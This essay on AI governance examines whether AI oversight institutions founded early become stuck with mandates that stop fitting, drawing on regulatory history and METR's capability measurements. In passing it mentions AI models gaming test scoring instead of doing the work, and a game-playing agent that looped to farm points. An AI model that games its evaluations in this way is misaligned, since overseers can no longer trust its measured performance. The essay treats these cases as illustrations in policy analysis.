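# The risk that AI institutions built early are held to mandates that no longer fit

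## Why AI oversight may have to be built before its task is known

Governments regulate dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, aircraft and medicines through permanent agencies that write rules, carry out inspections, and grant or refuse permission. They began setting up similar institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Many people who worry about AI want more of these institutions, and want them working by the time AI systems can do grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction.

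A competent public body takes years to build, so its founders have to begin before they know what the dangerous systems will look like, which companies will make them or how to test them. They also have to write its mandate, which will reflect the AI that exists at the time. The objection to starting early is that the technology will change while the mandate stays the same, and the country will have spent its effort on an institution that oversees the wrong thing and is hard to reform.

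### Mandate and capacity

An institution's mandate, the job its founders give it, has four parts. How bad an error in the mandate would be depends on which part is wrong. To illustrate the parts, suppose a legislature founds a Model Testing Office to examine AI models before companies release them.

- Its purpose is the harm it exists to prevent. The Office is there to stop AI models from giving people the means to kill on a large scale.
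- Its coverage is the set of things, firms and places it deals with. The Office deals with any chatbot that a company offers to the public in that country.
- Its powers are what it may lawfully do. The Office may demand access to a chatbot six weeks before release, and may forbid the release.
- Its methods are the procedures it must use. The Office must put a fixed list of two thousand questions to the chatbot and count the dangerous answers.

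Any of these can fail while the others still work. The list of questions could be useless after two years even if the purpose stays sound for fifty. Replacing a list is much easier than replacing an agency, unless the legislature wrote the list into the statute.

Capacity, by contrast, is what the institution can do in practice with its staff, expertise, test facilities, secure channels and access to information. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to design AI institutions, similarly separates an institution's capacity, by which Stix means infrastructure and people, from its purpose and its geography (who belongs to it and how far its jurisdiction reaches).

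Powers and capacity are easy to confuse, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a good deal of capacity and no legal powers. In 2026 four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how far AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact their findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Companies set the terms of outside testers' access, as Mother Jones points out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

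The Model Testing Office would have the opposite problem when it opened. It would have a legal right to demand any chatbot, but perhaps no staff who knew how to test one. A legislature can grant that right quickly, but it cannot create the skill by passing a law. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what a single evaluation involves. The testers connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six attempts at each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Some runs crash, and some tasks turn out to be faulty. Reviewers then check suspicious runs by hand for signs that the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. All this takes an experienced team at least one or two weeks, and METR says it cannot cover every release. After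 its May 2026 update, it still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Lead time

An institution's lead time is the time from the decision to create it to the day it can do its job. For the Model Testing Office, this would include drafting and passing the law, finding a budget, hiring people whom AI companies also want to hire, vetting them, building a secure laboratory, and developing and trying out test procedures. Lead times vary widely, and the European Union's AI Act, its general law on the technology, is an example near the slow end. Stix dates the European Commission's proposal for the Act to April 2021. The law was still not fully in force when the Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it meant to revise it, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. A small national testing body should take less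 time to set up than a broad statute for 27 countries, but it would still take longer than the few months between one generation of AI models and the next.

If the Office takes three years to set up and the dangerous capability arrives in year six, the legislature must decide by year three. But nobody knows the arrival date, and this uncertainty makes the deadline earlier. Suppose the government's advisers think year six most likely but see a one-in-ten chance that the capability arrives by year four. A government that accepts at most a one-in-ten risk of being late must have the Office running by year four, so it must decide by year one, five years before the most likely arrival date. In general, if *L* is the lead time and *t(q)* is the date by which the capability has arrived with probability *q*, a government that tolerates a risk *q* of being late must decide by *t(q) − L*.

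Greater uncertainty around the same central forecast makes early dates more probable, which strengthens the case for deciding now. But it also makes any mandate the legislature writes now less likely to fit later.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge of Aston University gave the underlying problem its standard form in 1980. To prevent a technology's harm, people must know that it will do harm and still be able to change it, but the knowledge and the ability tend to come at different times. According to Chesterman's summary in *When to Regulate AI*, control is possible in the early stages, but too little is known about the harmful consequences to warrant slowing the technology down. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge on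 the early stages: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

Chesterman gives the example of a British Royal Commission that studied the dangers of motor cars in 1906 and ranked dust first. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, which is very hard to reduce. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. These cases show how a sensible person might have written a mandate at the time, although neither involves a regulator that got stuck with one. If Britain had founded a motor regulator in 1906 with inspectors and a statutory test for dust, its founders would have been right that cars needed oversight, but the regulator would have had the wrong coverage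 and methods, and arguably the wrong purpose.

The objection to early AI institutions applies Collingridge's reasoning about technologies to the institutions themselves. An agency is easiest to shape when it is founded, which is also when its founders know least about its job. By the time they know what they should have built, staff, companies and courts have adapted to the agency as it is. Stix says that new AI institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that the ones governments set up in the next few years will constrain or catalyse what governments can do afterwards. She takes this from earlier work in political science and does not measure it for AI, so it is not yet a finding, but it is a reason to look at the record of other regulators.

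A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* defines as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The pacing problem is about relative speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma concerns what people know while they can still act, and would arise even for a technology that developed slowly. Chesterman contrasts technology, which can change exponentially, with social, economic and legal systems, which tend to change in small steps; a regulator that aims at near-term threats may find itself endlessly catching up. The two difficulties compound for an institution that takes a long time to set up, because its founders know little when they write the mandate and some of what they do know is out of date by the time the institution starts work.

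### How far AI moved in three years

Suppose the legislature had decided in late 2023 to create the Model Testing Office, and the Office had taken three years to set up. At the time of that decision, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photograph or search the internet, as Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the making of its own successors). A mandate built on chatbots and lists of questions would have been reasonable then. By late 2025, about a year before the Office would have been ready, Anthropic was claiming that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace messaging app.

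When the Office opens in late 2026, only the purpose still fits, out of the four parts of its mandate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that unreleased internal models were behind the speed-up in Anthropic's research. The Office covers only products offered to the public, so those models fall outside its coverage. Its power to forbid a release has no effect on a model already in use inside the company that made it. And a list of questions is a poor test of a system that spends hours taking actions.

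METR's time horizons quantify the change. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run unattended. METR gives GPT-5, which it added to its chart in August 2025, a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

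Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time for the time horizon on the earlier chart. If that rate held and an agency took three years to start work after the decision to found it, the horizon would double nine times in the meantime, growing about 500-fold. At half the rate, it would still grow more than 20-fold.

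The exact figures are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and said that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as it ran out of tasks that were hard for the models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The trend has held up better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while one plausible kind of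 error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more basic complaint is that tidy test tasks are unlike real work. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 4 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside AI companies and finds that models reach 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

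But the same sort of data looks different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own numbers. A manager who wants to hand work over probably needs a success rate of at least 80%, so Naam's reading is the relevant one there. But a testing agency has to consider an attacker who can easily try again, and one success in three may be enough for him. So I don't think Naam's figures are grounds for a legislature to relax, even if he is right about the forecasts.

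Founders also cannot count on AI progress keeping a steady pace. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. The redactions make that judgement hard to check, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a lead time of three years covers more change now than it did in 2023.

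Tests of AI capability have also gone out of date. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated it in January on a new suite of tasks, warned in May that the suite was no longer reliable at the top of its range, and published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on those that call for judgement, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. METR could revise its test because no statute prescribed the old one. A Model Testing Office with the March 2025 tasks written into its founding law would have needed the legislature's permission to change them.

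Collingridge advised spending less effort on predicting harms and more on keeping decisions flexible or reversible. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make a similar argument about AI in The Regulatory Review. They call it a fallacy that governments have only one chance to make rules, since the people who make rules can change them, but they concede that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited. Others propose that governments hire staff and build laboratories first and leave most of the rules for later. All of these proposals depend on whether a government can start early without committing to its early assumptions.

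## The argument that early mandates lock in, premise by premise

The case against founding AI institutions early has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Founders who start early must write the mandate from what they know at the time.
2. Once a mandate exists, it is hard to change.
3. Later AI systems will differ from today's in ways that matter to the mandate.
4. An institution with a badly fitting mandate does worse than one the same country could have founded later, knowing more.
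5. So founding early has a cost, and the cost may exceed the value of the lead time.

The argument depends on all four premises. If a legislature could rewrite a mandate quickly, a bad fit would hardly matter, and if AI had stayed as it was in 2023, a rigid mandate would do little harm. Someone who accepts all four premises can still want to start now, because even an institution with a badly fitting mandate may catch some dangers that would otherwise be missed.

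### Who makes the argument

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the broadest recent version of this argument. They hold that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that mistakes in a statute outlast the technology that prompted it. They would rely mostly on the common law, the rules on negligence, defective products, defamation and similar matters that judges develop case by case. Judges can apply a standard such as reasonable care to new facts without first defining "AI model". Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have foreseen when drafting a statute. If legislators insist on a new law, Dickinson and Frazier would have it expire unless renewed, or take effect only when the government can enforce it, but they doubt that politicians have the patience for this.

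Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He worries about companies growing powerful enough to overshadow governments. He thinks openly available models might be a counterweight or might be a terrible idea, and says he doesn't know which. He fears that a legislature will settle such questions by accident before anyone can answer them. In 2024, Ball opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have restricted the development of the largest models, but he supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He evidently thinks the right moment to legislate depends on the evidence and can arrive quickly.

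Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, accepts much of the argument as it applies to rules but rejects it for institutions. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) says that advocates who pushed for binding AI rules after ChatGPT's release used up credibility warning about dangers that had not yet appeared, especially AI-assisted pathogens, and united opponents who will organise faster next time. But Leicht counts the AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, as the success of the period. They built expertise and met little resistance, and he thinks advocates should have put more of their effort into them.

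So only Dickinson and Frazier come close to opposing new AI institutions in general. Ball objects to big, ambitious steps, and Leicht to comprehensive rules. Applied to the Model Testing Office (the imaginary agency that examines chatbots before release), most of their objections concern its powers and methods, so a government could accept those objections and still open the Office.

### Writing from present knowledge

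The first premise seems obviously true, though founders can choose how much of their present knowledge to write down. Stating the Office's purpose, to keep AI from helping people kill on a large scale, takes little technical knowledge. Writing its list of two thousand questions takes a lot, but the legislature could leave that to the Office's staff. On this view, the premise is a warning against putting too much detail in a statute.

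A theory of how the US Congress designs agencies suggests that leaving detail out of a mandate does not fully solve the problem. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that the legislators who pass a law have struck a bargain and fear that the agency will depart from it. They can spell out what they want if they know it, but when knowledge is changing too fast for that, they control the agency through its procedures, such as whom it must hear, how much evidence it needs and who bears the burden of proof. For example, a company has to prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. Legislators may not know which policy they will want in ten years, but they know which groups they want to have a say, so they build an agency that "mirrors the politics at the time of enactment".

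A founding law with no technical content can therefore go out of date. A legislature that set up the Office in 2023 would have given a formal say to the companies then selling chatbots and the groups then complaining about them. Developers and victims of later systems would have had to struggle to get the same say. The theory is about the United States, where Congress and the President distrust each other's influence over agencies. McCubbins and colleagues illustrate it mainly with air pollution. It probably applies less strongly where one party controls both the executive and the legislature.

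### Why mandates resist change

Four mechanisms could make the second premise true, and the first is increasing returns. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) uses "path dependence" for a process in which each step in one direction makes another more likely, because switching keeps getting harder. It gives the example of an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises that colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while the hundredth changes the shares by less than one percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict what they will be, and chance in the first few draws affects them more than anything later.

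Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which technologies behave in this way, and from Douglass North the claim that institutions meet the same conditions. The Model Testing Office would meet all of them:

- Set-up costs are high. The Office has paid for a laboratory that suits chatbots, and its managers want to use it.
- People learn by doing. The staff become good at writing questions, so any unfamiliar method looks worse by comparison.
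- People gain from doing the same as others. Once foreign testers adopt the list, everyone can compare results, and whoever drops it loses the comparison.
- Expectations fulfil themselves. Companies expect the list to stay, so nobody invests in an alternative.

This can happen even if the Office's managers follow an economist's advice and ignore money they cannot get back, because, as Pierson points out, their earlier investments go on producing benefits. A new method has to be enough of an improvement to cover the cost of replacing the laboratory and retraining the staff.

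The second mechanism is the number of people who can block a change. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, gives this as the reason why abolishing a large programme is so difficult in the United States. A simplified version of the model in McCubbins and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President prefer strictness levels of 2, 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale, that each can block a new law, and that each favours the option closest to its preferred level. The present law has a strictness of 3. The House blocks anything stricter, and the other two block anything laxer. Then the technology changes, and the same text has the effect of a 7. All three still have the same preferences, so the House and the Senate would like to return to 3, but the President prefers 7 and vetoes the correction.

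In the original model, an agency or a court shifts the policy, but the blocking works the same way if technology shifts it. McCubbins and colleagues think the courts caused such a shift in the US clean-air law of 1970. Courts read the law as imposing a duty to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, which its drafters had arguably not expected. Congress and the President could not substantially change that reading, and in 1977 they changed the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures to protect themselves from further surprises.

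Third, people outside the legislature come to depend on the rules. Dickinson and Frazier describe how companies rearrange their business around a statute, and how the work of complying with it creates a constituency for keeping it. They cite the environmental impact statements that US law has required for decades. One may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the Government Accountability Office found little information on what the analyses cost or achieve. This shows that a costly procedure can last without anyone proving its worth, though it may still have benefits that no one has documented.

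Finally, legislators may deliberately make a mandate hard to change. A majority that expects to lose power wants to protect its agency from its successors. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, observes that such majorities often build "structures that even they cannot control", because they cannot shut their opponents out without shutting themselves out too. McCubbins and colleagues explain slow procedures in the same way. An agency that must announce a rule, invite comments, hold a hearing and write up its reasons cannot surprise anyone, so the groups behind the original law have time to object. McCubbins and colleagues still expect such an agency to change when its favoured groups want something different. An AI institution of this kind would adapt to a new technology only if the groups its founders had favoured wanted it to.

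These mechanisms are plausible, but an agency's long life alone does not prove that any of them explains it, because the agency may last simply by doing its job well. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term "path dependence" now covers almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns.

Mandates also change. McCubbins and colleagues themselves note that the federal government altered its methods of regulating air pollution four times between 1961 and 1970. Pierson grants that governments can sometimes move a whole society onto a new path, as Britain's did when it adopted the metric system, though he adds that this switch was fairly easy. A crisis can also overcome resistance that argument cannot. The United States created its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only after malpractice in the finance industry in the 2000s.

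Reform that follows a crisis is little help when the institution exists to prevent that crisis. The Model Testing Office will have failed if it gets a workable mandate only after someone has used an AI model to spread a disease. The air-pollution record is more encouraging. Those four changes came within 15 years of the first federal law, passed in 1955, while few people had much invested in any one method. This fits Pierson's urn, where switching is easiest near the start. If this holds generally, a mandate that proves wrong after three years is much easier to repair than one that proves wrong after thirty, and AI moves fast enough to expose many errors early. However, this is only one case, and it helps only if the founders' successors use those early years to fix the mandate.

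### Lock-in, capture, delay and drift

An institution can keep doing the wrong thing for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose that in 2030 the Office still asks chatbots its two thousand questions, although everyone involved knows that they learn nothing useful from the answers.

If the list is in the statute and no majority will put in the time and political effort to amend it, the problem is lock-in. If instead the director can change the list at will but keeps it because the largest companies pass easily and their smaller rivals do not, the problem is capture, the control of a regulator by the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler thought capture was the norm. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his claim that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A more flexible mandate would not help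 a captured Office, and might make matters worse by giving the director more to trade with the industry.

The Office may instead have a better test but be only halfway through the hearings it must hold before adopting it. This delay is temporary, unlike lock-in. But if the hearings take three years and the models change every few months, each new test will be out of date by the time the Office adopts it, and the delay will have almost the same effect as lock-in. Dickinson adds that agencies facing increasingly heavy procedures may stop making rules altogether, which lawyers call ossification.

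Drift is a change in a rule's effects while its text stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, developed the idea to explain how American social protection shrank although most public programmes survived. Employers' health insurance was reaching fewer people, and in the early 1990s reformers tried to extend coverage to compensate. Opponents defeated the plan, which left people less protected than before even though no programme had been cut. Hacker stresses that drift can be deliberate as well as accidental, because opponents can weaken a policy by blocking updates to it. A company that wants the Office to be harmless could wait for chatbots to become unimportant and lobby against any extension of the Office's coverage, without campaigning to abolish it.

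Drift does not always lead to lock-in. Galvin and Hacker studied labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. They argue that drift creates new interests and alliances that respond to the disruption, within limits set by the drift itself.

A mandate can also be adapted without legislation through conversion, which is the use of an existing mandate for a purpose or technology its drafters did not have in mind. Dickinson and Frazier expect this to happen with defamation law. Liability has never depended on whether a person composed the false words, only on whether someone was to blame for publishing them, so courts could apply the old rule to a chatbot's output. Even a mandate that is impossible to amend can serve a new purpose if its wording leaves room for it.

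### Whether the technology will change in ways that matter

The European Union's AI Act provides the most direct evidence for the third premise. Leicht's *A Moving Target* recounts how the Act's drafters twice aimed at the leading approach of the day. They first targeted AI systems in particular uses, just before the field turned to general-purpose models. They then added a late provision with compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which extra duties apply) and duties to fulfil before release. These provisions became confusing when developers began to improve models by using more computation when the models ran, and to release them in small steps.

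Leicht doubts that better forecasting would have saved early institutions. Chip purchases are visible, but the same chips can be used for almost any approach to AI, and a research breakthrough may not become public until a company has built it into a product. Waiting for effects on jobs or growth might mean finding out too late.

The same episode is weaker evidence that mandates resist change. Although the changes came late, the drafters corrected the Act once before it passed, and officials kept adjusting it through a Code of Practice, which ranks below the statute.

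Some parts of an AI institution's job also stay the same when the technology changes. Leicht himself lists measures that make sense whichever technique wins, including whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing, although he thinks they are far too small for the problem. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that AI seemed to be heading towards agents that work by themselves for longer and longer, are trained by trial and reward, and use a lot of computation as they work. He warned that such snapshots are unreliable, but his has held up rather well. METR's time horizons have since moved in the direction he described, although fifteen months is a short time in the life of a mandate.

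Ball's doubts extend beyond technique. He does not know whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, or whether the main danger will be AI that escapes control or people who control too much AI. If a legislature guesses wrong on these questions, it will give the institution the wrong purpose, and letting the institution choose its own test methods will not correct that.

### Whether a later founder would do better

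An institution whose mandate no longer fits can do more harm than good. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a government that requires audits but lacks the experts to evaluate them gets paperwork and the appearance of oversight, while attention to the most important safety problems declines. Ball told Wiblin that regulation could bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent, as would happen if rules against dangerous models eliminated open models and left a few companies in charge.

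But the premise compares the early institution with a later one, whose founders will not be free to write any mandate they choose. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's political power. Policymakers learn what a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they learn as the industry grows. Growth also brings the industry money, jobs in many electoral districts and public sympathy, which it can turn into political power. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, was the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. By the time policymakers know the right rule, they may be unable to pass it.

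Callander adds that technology can become locked in even without a regulator. The first companies in a market also gain influence first, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers worried about such lobbying will imitate those companies instead of trying something different. He suggests that governments keep control by creating an AI agency early, or at least by assigning authority over AI to an existing agency before the industry can seek out a friendly one. His chapter is theoretical and does not measure how fast the industry's power grows.

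Callander and Dickinson both think organised companies have more political influence than a scattered public, but they reach opposite conclusions. Dickinson expects the large technology companies to shape any early rules, while Callander expects them to shape late rules even more. As long as the AI industry is still growing, Callander has the stronger argument, at least about timing.

Waiting may also teach governments little. Work by Callander and Li, which Callander summarises, shows that policymakers have difficulty getting companies to reveal what they know about a product's harms, and that competition makes this harder. Waiting will not help a government learn what companies withhold, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much that can be. Dickinson, drawing on Friedrich Hayek, argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed knowledge scattered among millions of people.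 Much of that knowledge will be just as scattered in 2036, so this point supports modest rules at any date but gives little reason to wait.

Dickinson and Frazier would reply that we can learn from lawsuits. This is convincing for false statements and car accidents, which are common and each do limited damage. It is much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, where the first case could be catastrophic. Ball says it is reasonable to argue that insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely disasters. Dickinson and Frazier also allow narrow, temporary statutes where a systemic risk is truly new. Someone who thinks AI poses such a risk could accept most of their essay and still want a testing agency.

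### Premature and aged mandates

Most of the evidence about mandates that no longer fit comes from older regulators, and it counts against starting early only where the mandate was premature, meaning that it was written before the technology had taken its lasting form. An aged mandate fitted a mature technology when it was written, but a different technology later overtook it. Such a mandate supports the second premise, that mandates persist, but a legislature that had waited ten years would have written much the same one.

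To support the whole argument, an example must show a single institution whose mandate was premature and then proved hard to change. The examples in Dickinson and Frazier don't show this. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and courts now struggle to apply it to works that people make with AI. The law has aged even though Congress tried to allow for new technology, but waiting until 1986 would not have told Congress about chatbots. SB 1047, with its compute threshold, may well have been premature, but it never became law, so nobody found out whether California would have corrected it. New York's RAISE Act, which they also criticise for its threshold, is too new to show whether it will be hard to change.

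The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose criticism Pierson discusses, say that a bad path counts as a mistake only if people could have chosen better with what they knew at the time. Pierson answers that most social scientists want to know why societies take the paths they do, including unavoidable ones, but he accepts that the standard is probably right for policy. The founders of an AI institution have alternatives they can know about, since they can wait, or start now and write less into the law. A historical case therefore counts against early founding only if waiting or writing less into the law would have avoided the error.

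Founding an institution later can also improve one part of its mandate without improving another. Suppose again that Britain had founded a motor regulator in 1906, with a statutory test for dust and no power over exhaust gases. A founder in 1930 would probably have left out the dust test, but would have been hardly more likely than one in 1906 to think of carbon dioxide.

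## Definitions and thresholds that stop tracking their purpose

The law that creates the Model Testing Office has to specify which models it covers. Nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them, so legislators have to use a proxy for danger that a company can check beforehand, such as how it sells a model or how much computation it used in training. The rule works only while the proxy picks out roughly the right models.

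Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by completing the course. Instead it drove in tight circles, crashing into other boats, because it could collect the same bonuses there again and again.

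Winter and Bullock explain legal misspecification with a rule imagined by H.L.A. Hart, which bans vehicles from a park. Hart was interested in whether the rule covers doubtful cases such as bicycles and toy cars, but that ambiguity is separate from misspecification, which depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it bans vehicles that don't produce them. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the rule is under-inclusive because anyone can walk in with a speaker, and still over-inclusive because it bans quiet cars. A rule that fitted well at first can also stop serving its purpose without any change in its wording, for instance when people start flying drones over the park.

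Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. The risk for an early AI institution depends on how soon its definitions and thresholds will stop serving their purpose, and how hard they will then be to replace.

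### Digital tape and the MP3 player

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is probably the best-known rule written for a technology that never became widely used. In the 1980s, electronics companies began selling recorders that copied music digitally, so a copy of a copy sounded as good as the original. Record companies feared losing sales, and the manufacturers feared lawsuits. In 1991 the two industries reached a deal, which Congress made law. Manufacturers would build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and pay a royalty on each recorder and blank tape. In return, nobody could sue them or their customers over private copying.

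The bargain applied only to a "digital audio recording device", which had to be designed or marketed mainly for copying a "digital musical recording". Such a recording was an object that held "only sounds" and material incidental to them. An object that also held computer programs did not count.

In 1998 the record companies sued the maker of the Rio, a portable MP3 player that users loaded from a personal computer, under the Audio Home Recording Act. O’Scannlain (1999) wrote the appeals court's decision in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*. The court held that the Rio fell outside the Act because it copied from a hard drive, which holds word processors and databases as well as songs, and so was not copying a "digital musical recording". The lower court had resisted this reading because any manufacturer could then escape the law by passing the music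 through a computer, which "would effectively eviscerate" it. O’Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

Winter and Bullock treat the case as a failure of humility. Congress was confident that digital tape recorders would soon be in every home, and wrote detailed rules for a product that few people had bought. Winter and Bullock suggest that a looser definition might have brought the Rio and later the iPod under the royalty scheme.

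However, Congress had left computers out on purpose. Edwards (2020), in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc*, describes how legislators consulted the computer industry and then replaced a broad term, "phonorecord", with the narrow one that later exempted the Rio. A participant in the negotiations said in an affidavit that the industry would otherwise have fought the bill. The drafters therefore knew that computers could copy music, but they seem to have underestimated how much music would soon pass through them.

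This weakens the Act as an argument for waiting. A Congress that legislated in 1999 would have known about MP3 files, but it would also have faced a larger computer industry that still wanted to be exempt. It would have had a better idea of the right rule but been less likely to pass it, as in Callander's race between learning and political power.

A wider definition would not have made the copy control work either. The system read codes that recorded whether a file was an original or a copy, and MP3 files generally had no such codes. Under the technical standard, a compliant device had to treat a file without codes as an original, which people could copy without limit. O'Scannlain pointed out that the Rio, which could not pass its files to any other device, allowed less copying than the system did. The royalty might have survived a change of technology, but the method of copy control would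 have needed replacing however many devices the Act covered.

Congress did not revise the definition after the Rio case. In 2014, an alliance of artists and record companies sued General Motors, Ford and others over car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive. Edwards decided the appeal in 2020 under the 1992 wording. Because the drives held more than sounds, the carmakers owed nothing. The court also rejected the alliance's argument that the part of the drive set aside for music should count as a separate object.

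### Nevada's driverless cars

A badly drafted definition does not always last for decades. In 2011 Nevada became the first US state to authorise driverless cars, according to Stinnesbeck's briefing for the state's legislature. The law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for them. That April, while the bill was awaiting a hearing, Stanford CIS (2011) praised the state for acting so early but had a reservation about the bill's definition.

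Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars covered any vehicle that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (*NRS 482A.020*). Winter and Bullock recount that, soon after the law passed, commentators noticed that many ordinary new cars had collision avoidance or similar systems that briefly took control from the driver. Read literally, the law imposed the rules for driverless cars on these cars too.

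The legislature fixed this in 2013. Its new definition excluded emergency braking, parking assistance, adaptive cruise control and several other systems by name, unless they allowed the car to drive without human control or monitoring (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2014). In 2017 the legislature changed its approach again, and *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 482A.030* now defines an autonomous vehicle as one built to operate at level 3, 4 or 5 on a scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. Winter and Bullock describe the 2013 change as a repeal and replacement, but the statute's history lists it as an amendment.

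Nevada's definition was premature, since driverless cars were still experimental. But it already failed to fit the ordinary cars of 2011, so more careful drafting would have prevented the error without any delay. The repair took only two years because everyone with influence over it wanted it. Carmakers did not want the definition to cover their new models by accident, and the state was trying to attract the industry. Any repair to the Audio Home Recording Act, by contrast, would have imposed royalties on companies that did not owe them and wanted to keep it that way.

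This difference may hold more generally, because people burdened by an over-inclusive rule complain, while those missed by an under-inclusive rule benefit and have every reason to keep quiet. If so, the Model Testing Office will soon hear about harmless chatbots that it covers by mistake, but much less from the developers of dangerous models that it fails to cover. Two cases cannot establish that the pattern is general, but they give founders a reason to worry more about gaps in coverage than about excess.

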